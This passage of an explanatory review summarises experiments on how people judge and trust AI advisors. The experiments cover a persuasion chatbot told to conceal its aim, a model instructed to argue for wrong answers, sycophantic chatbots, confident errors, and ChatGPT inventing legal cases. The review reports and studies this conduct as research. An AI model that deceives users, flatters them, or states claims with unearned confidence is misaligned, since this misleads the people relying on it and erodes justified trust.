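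Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no disclosure, 13.1 with the AI label, and 6.3 with the instructions. The label gave people no new information, since at least 98% of every group knew they were talking to an AI. The instructions made people argue back more, rate the conversation as more manipulative, view the campaign behind the chatbot more critically, and support stronger penalties against it.

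All three groups already knew that the chatbot was contacting them on behalf of "a campaign promoting this policy". Knowing that an interested party was behind the conversation evidently didn't put people fully on their guard, but reading the chatbot's orders did. This may explain why the bank's disclosed interest and the "Sponsored" labels had so little effect. Another possible reason is that people have political opinions to fall back on, but know little about a fund or book they have never heard of. The order to hide the chatbot's aim may also have been the part that alarmed people, but the experiment can't separate the effect of that order from the effect of the rest of the disclosure.

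Rauchfleisch and Jungherr didn't measure whether people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones, and some of the arguments people resisted may have been sound.

### Honest error or deception

In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, participants learned the right answer after each conversation but had to work out for themselves why their advisor was wrong. At the end, they rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was that the advisor had made honest errors and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers.

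| Advisor's record in the first four conversations | Honest error | Deliberate deception |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Right half the time | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Never right | 5.7 | 5.9 |

As the advisor got worse, both ratings rose by nearly the same amount. The researchers had told the model to argue for the wrong answers, though it could have answered correctly. They conclude that people are poor at telling ignorance from malice.

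However, the participants had little evidence. An advisor who guesses on two-choice questions gets four in a row wrong about 6% of the time, so four wrong answers should raise some suspicion. But the questions were tricky enough to mislead most people, so an honest advisor could easily have gotten all four wrong. The consent form also mentioned that the study involved some deception, which may be why even the advisor with a perfect record scored 4.2.

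The fourth experiment suggests that the difficulty isn't specific to machines. People who talked to a human advisor didn't differ significantly from those who talked to GPT-5 in how much error or deception they suspected, although people found GPT-5 more reliable and likeable.

It would be useful to distinguish an advisor who misleads deliberately from one who is ignorant. If an advisor always argues for the wrong one of two answers, a listener who realises this can pick the other. An ignorant advisor is right about half the time, so picking the other answer doesn't help.

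### An advisor that agrees

Since a chatbot's flattery doesn't come from anyone who visibly wants something, users may take its agreement as a sign of good judgement.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how sycophancy, meaning an AI's readiness to endorse what users have done, affects trust. In one experiment, 804 people read about a quarrel from the point of view of someone whom most outside readers had judged to be in the wrong, then saw an AI reply that either took that person's side or didn't. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

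In both experiments, people trusted the agreeing AI more, rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, and were more willing to use it again. In the first experiment, agreement raised trust even though the AI sided with someone most readers had judged wrong, which is a poor sign of competence. Personal quarrels have no agreed correct answer, though, so people may have been rewarding comfort as much as accuracy. They also didn't know that the researchers had set one chatbot up to agree, and they might have trusted it less if they had known.

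People may trust a chatbot even when they notice that it is sycophantic. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person. On average, they judged the chatbot both more sycophantic and more trustworthy than the human advisor. Their donations were no different from those of people who had received no advice, so the higher trust did not make the chatbot's advice more influential.

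### Does distrust of people lead to trust in AI?

People who worry about human motives may turn to a machine because it seems to have none. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) calls this "deferred trust". The study asked 55 Colombian students whom they would consult in 30 situations, such as wanting to know when the light bulb was invented or wanting revenge. The options were an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult and a priest. Students chose adults most often overall (35%), followed by AI (28%), but in a group of nine mostly factual situations they chose AI 74% of the time.

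The researchers then used a machine-learning model to predict who would choose AI in three of the situations where it was popular. Students who reported less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose it.

The title's causal claim goes well beyond this evidence. The researchers measured trust but didn't vary it, so something else could explain both the distrust and the choice. The task also creates part of the link, because a student who would never consult a priest has to pick one of the four other options, and AI was the most popular of them in these situations. The predictions were also weak, with an AUC between 0.54 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers emphasise average precision, which was above 0.86, but random guessing also does well on that measure when most people choose AI.

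On average, the students reported more trust in adults and peers than in AI, which gives little sign that they were turning away from human advice in general. To test whether distrust of a human advisor leads people to consult an AI more often, researchers could tell a random half of participants something that undermines trust in the advisor, such as that the advisor earns a hidden commission, and then compare how often the two halves consult an AI.

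### What a confident claim costs a person

People's other safeguard works through the speaker's reputation. Suppose that sounding sure, compared with hedging, earns a speaker 10 points of standing if the claim is right and costs 40 if it is wrong. It pays only when

p × 10 > (1 − p) × 40

where p is the chance of being right, so only when p is above 80%. Listeners can then take a confident tone as a sign that the speaker has good grounds. In effect, the speaker has made a commitment and will pay for breaking it.

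*Speaker trustworthiness* (Pozzi and Mazzarella, 2023) summarises work by Vullioud and colleagues (2017) in which people believed confident human speakers more but punished them more when they were wrong. People also punished these speakers more than those they had trusted for other reasons, such as a good record.

Pozzi and Mazzarella asked whether people excuse a confident mistake if it was based on good evidence. Participants read statements from two witnesses to a car accident who identified the same passenger, one with confidence and one without. They rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6 after reading the statements, after learning whether the identification was right, and after learning what it was based on. In the first experiment (108 people), both witnesses were wrong, but the passenger had an identical twin. In the second (109 people), both were right, but they couldn't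 have seen the passenger's face.

| Witness | At first | After learning if he was right | After learning his evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, wrong, good evidence | 4.38 | 2.67 | 4.07 |
| Unconfident, wrong, good evidence | 3.79 | 4.10 | 3.94 |
| Confident, right, weak evidence | 4.42 | 4.79 | 3.43 |
| Unconfident, right, weak evidence | 4.03 | 4.10 | 3.94 |

The confident witness lost a lot of credibility for being wrong and regained most of it when his mistake turned out to be understandable. The lucky witness lost credibility even though he had been right. People therefore hold speakers responsible for claiming more certainty than their evidence supports, as well as for being wrong.

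### Confident errors in a betting game

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether confident errors also damage trust in a machine. Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. For each one, they judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned whether they were correct.

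Throughout the experiment, a control group saw answers from an AI that was right about 70% of the time and less confident when it was wrong. Another group saw ten answers like these, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more like the first ten. After the errors, this group bet about 5 cents on average and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the control group. In a follow-up that varied the number of errors, a single confident error had no significant effect on bets, but five still lowered them 25 questions later.

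A third group instead saw five right answers given with very low confidence. This lowered bets less than confident errors did, but average earnings still fell to 4.2 cents per question, compared with 5.2 in the control group and 4.0 in the group that saw confident errors. The unconfident witness, by contrast, lost no credibility for turning out to be right. Participants in the game had almost no information except the AI's stated confidence, so it was less useful to them when it was either too high or too low.

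The game supports the idea that people lose trust after confident errors, but it doesn't isolate the effect of confidence. Five wrong answers in a row might have lowered bets even if the AI had sounded unsure, and no group saw an unsure AI make those errors. A bet also measured how sure people were of their own verdict, so a high bet could mean they were sure the AI was wrong. And because the AI gave no reasons, the game can't show whether people would have excused it for errors based on good evidence, as they excused the witness.

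### A penalty the speaker doesn't feel

A witness who loses credibility has a reason to be more careful next time, and so do other witnesses who hear about it. The simulated AI's confidence came from a fixed random procedure, so participants' bets could not change it. Losing trust in the AI protected participants somewhat from its later errors, but could not reduce how often it made them.

A real chatbot may apologise when a user corrects it, but it too has no reputation of its own to protect. In the inequality above, the penalty for a confident error is therefore zero for the model, and sounding sure is always to its advantage. Listeners can then judge its accuracy from its tone only if the developers have trained it to match its tone to its accuracy.

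The company behind a model does have a reputation, and users who catch errors can leave. But many errors go unnoticed, and users may reward the wrong qualities. Participants preferred the chatbot that agreed with them in Cheng and colleagues' experiments and the more confident agent in Zhou and colleagues' trivia game. Developers could penalize overconfidence themselves by training models with a score that subtracts more for confident errors than for hedged ones.

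People can also hold someone other than the AI responsible. Participants who read the political chatbot's instructions wanted to penalise the campaign, and the Manhattan judge sanctioned the lawyers who had filed cases invented by ChatGPT. A professional who signs a model's answer takes responsibility for it, as with anything else they sign, and so has a reason to check it first. When someone asks a chatbot a question at home, no professional has taken responsibility for the answer.
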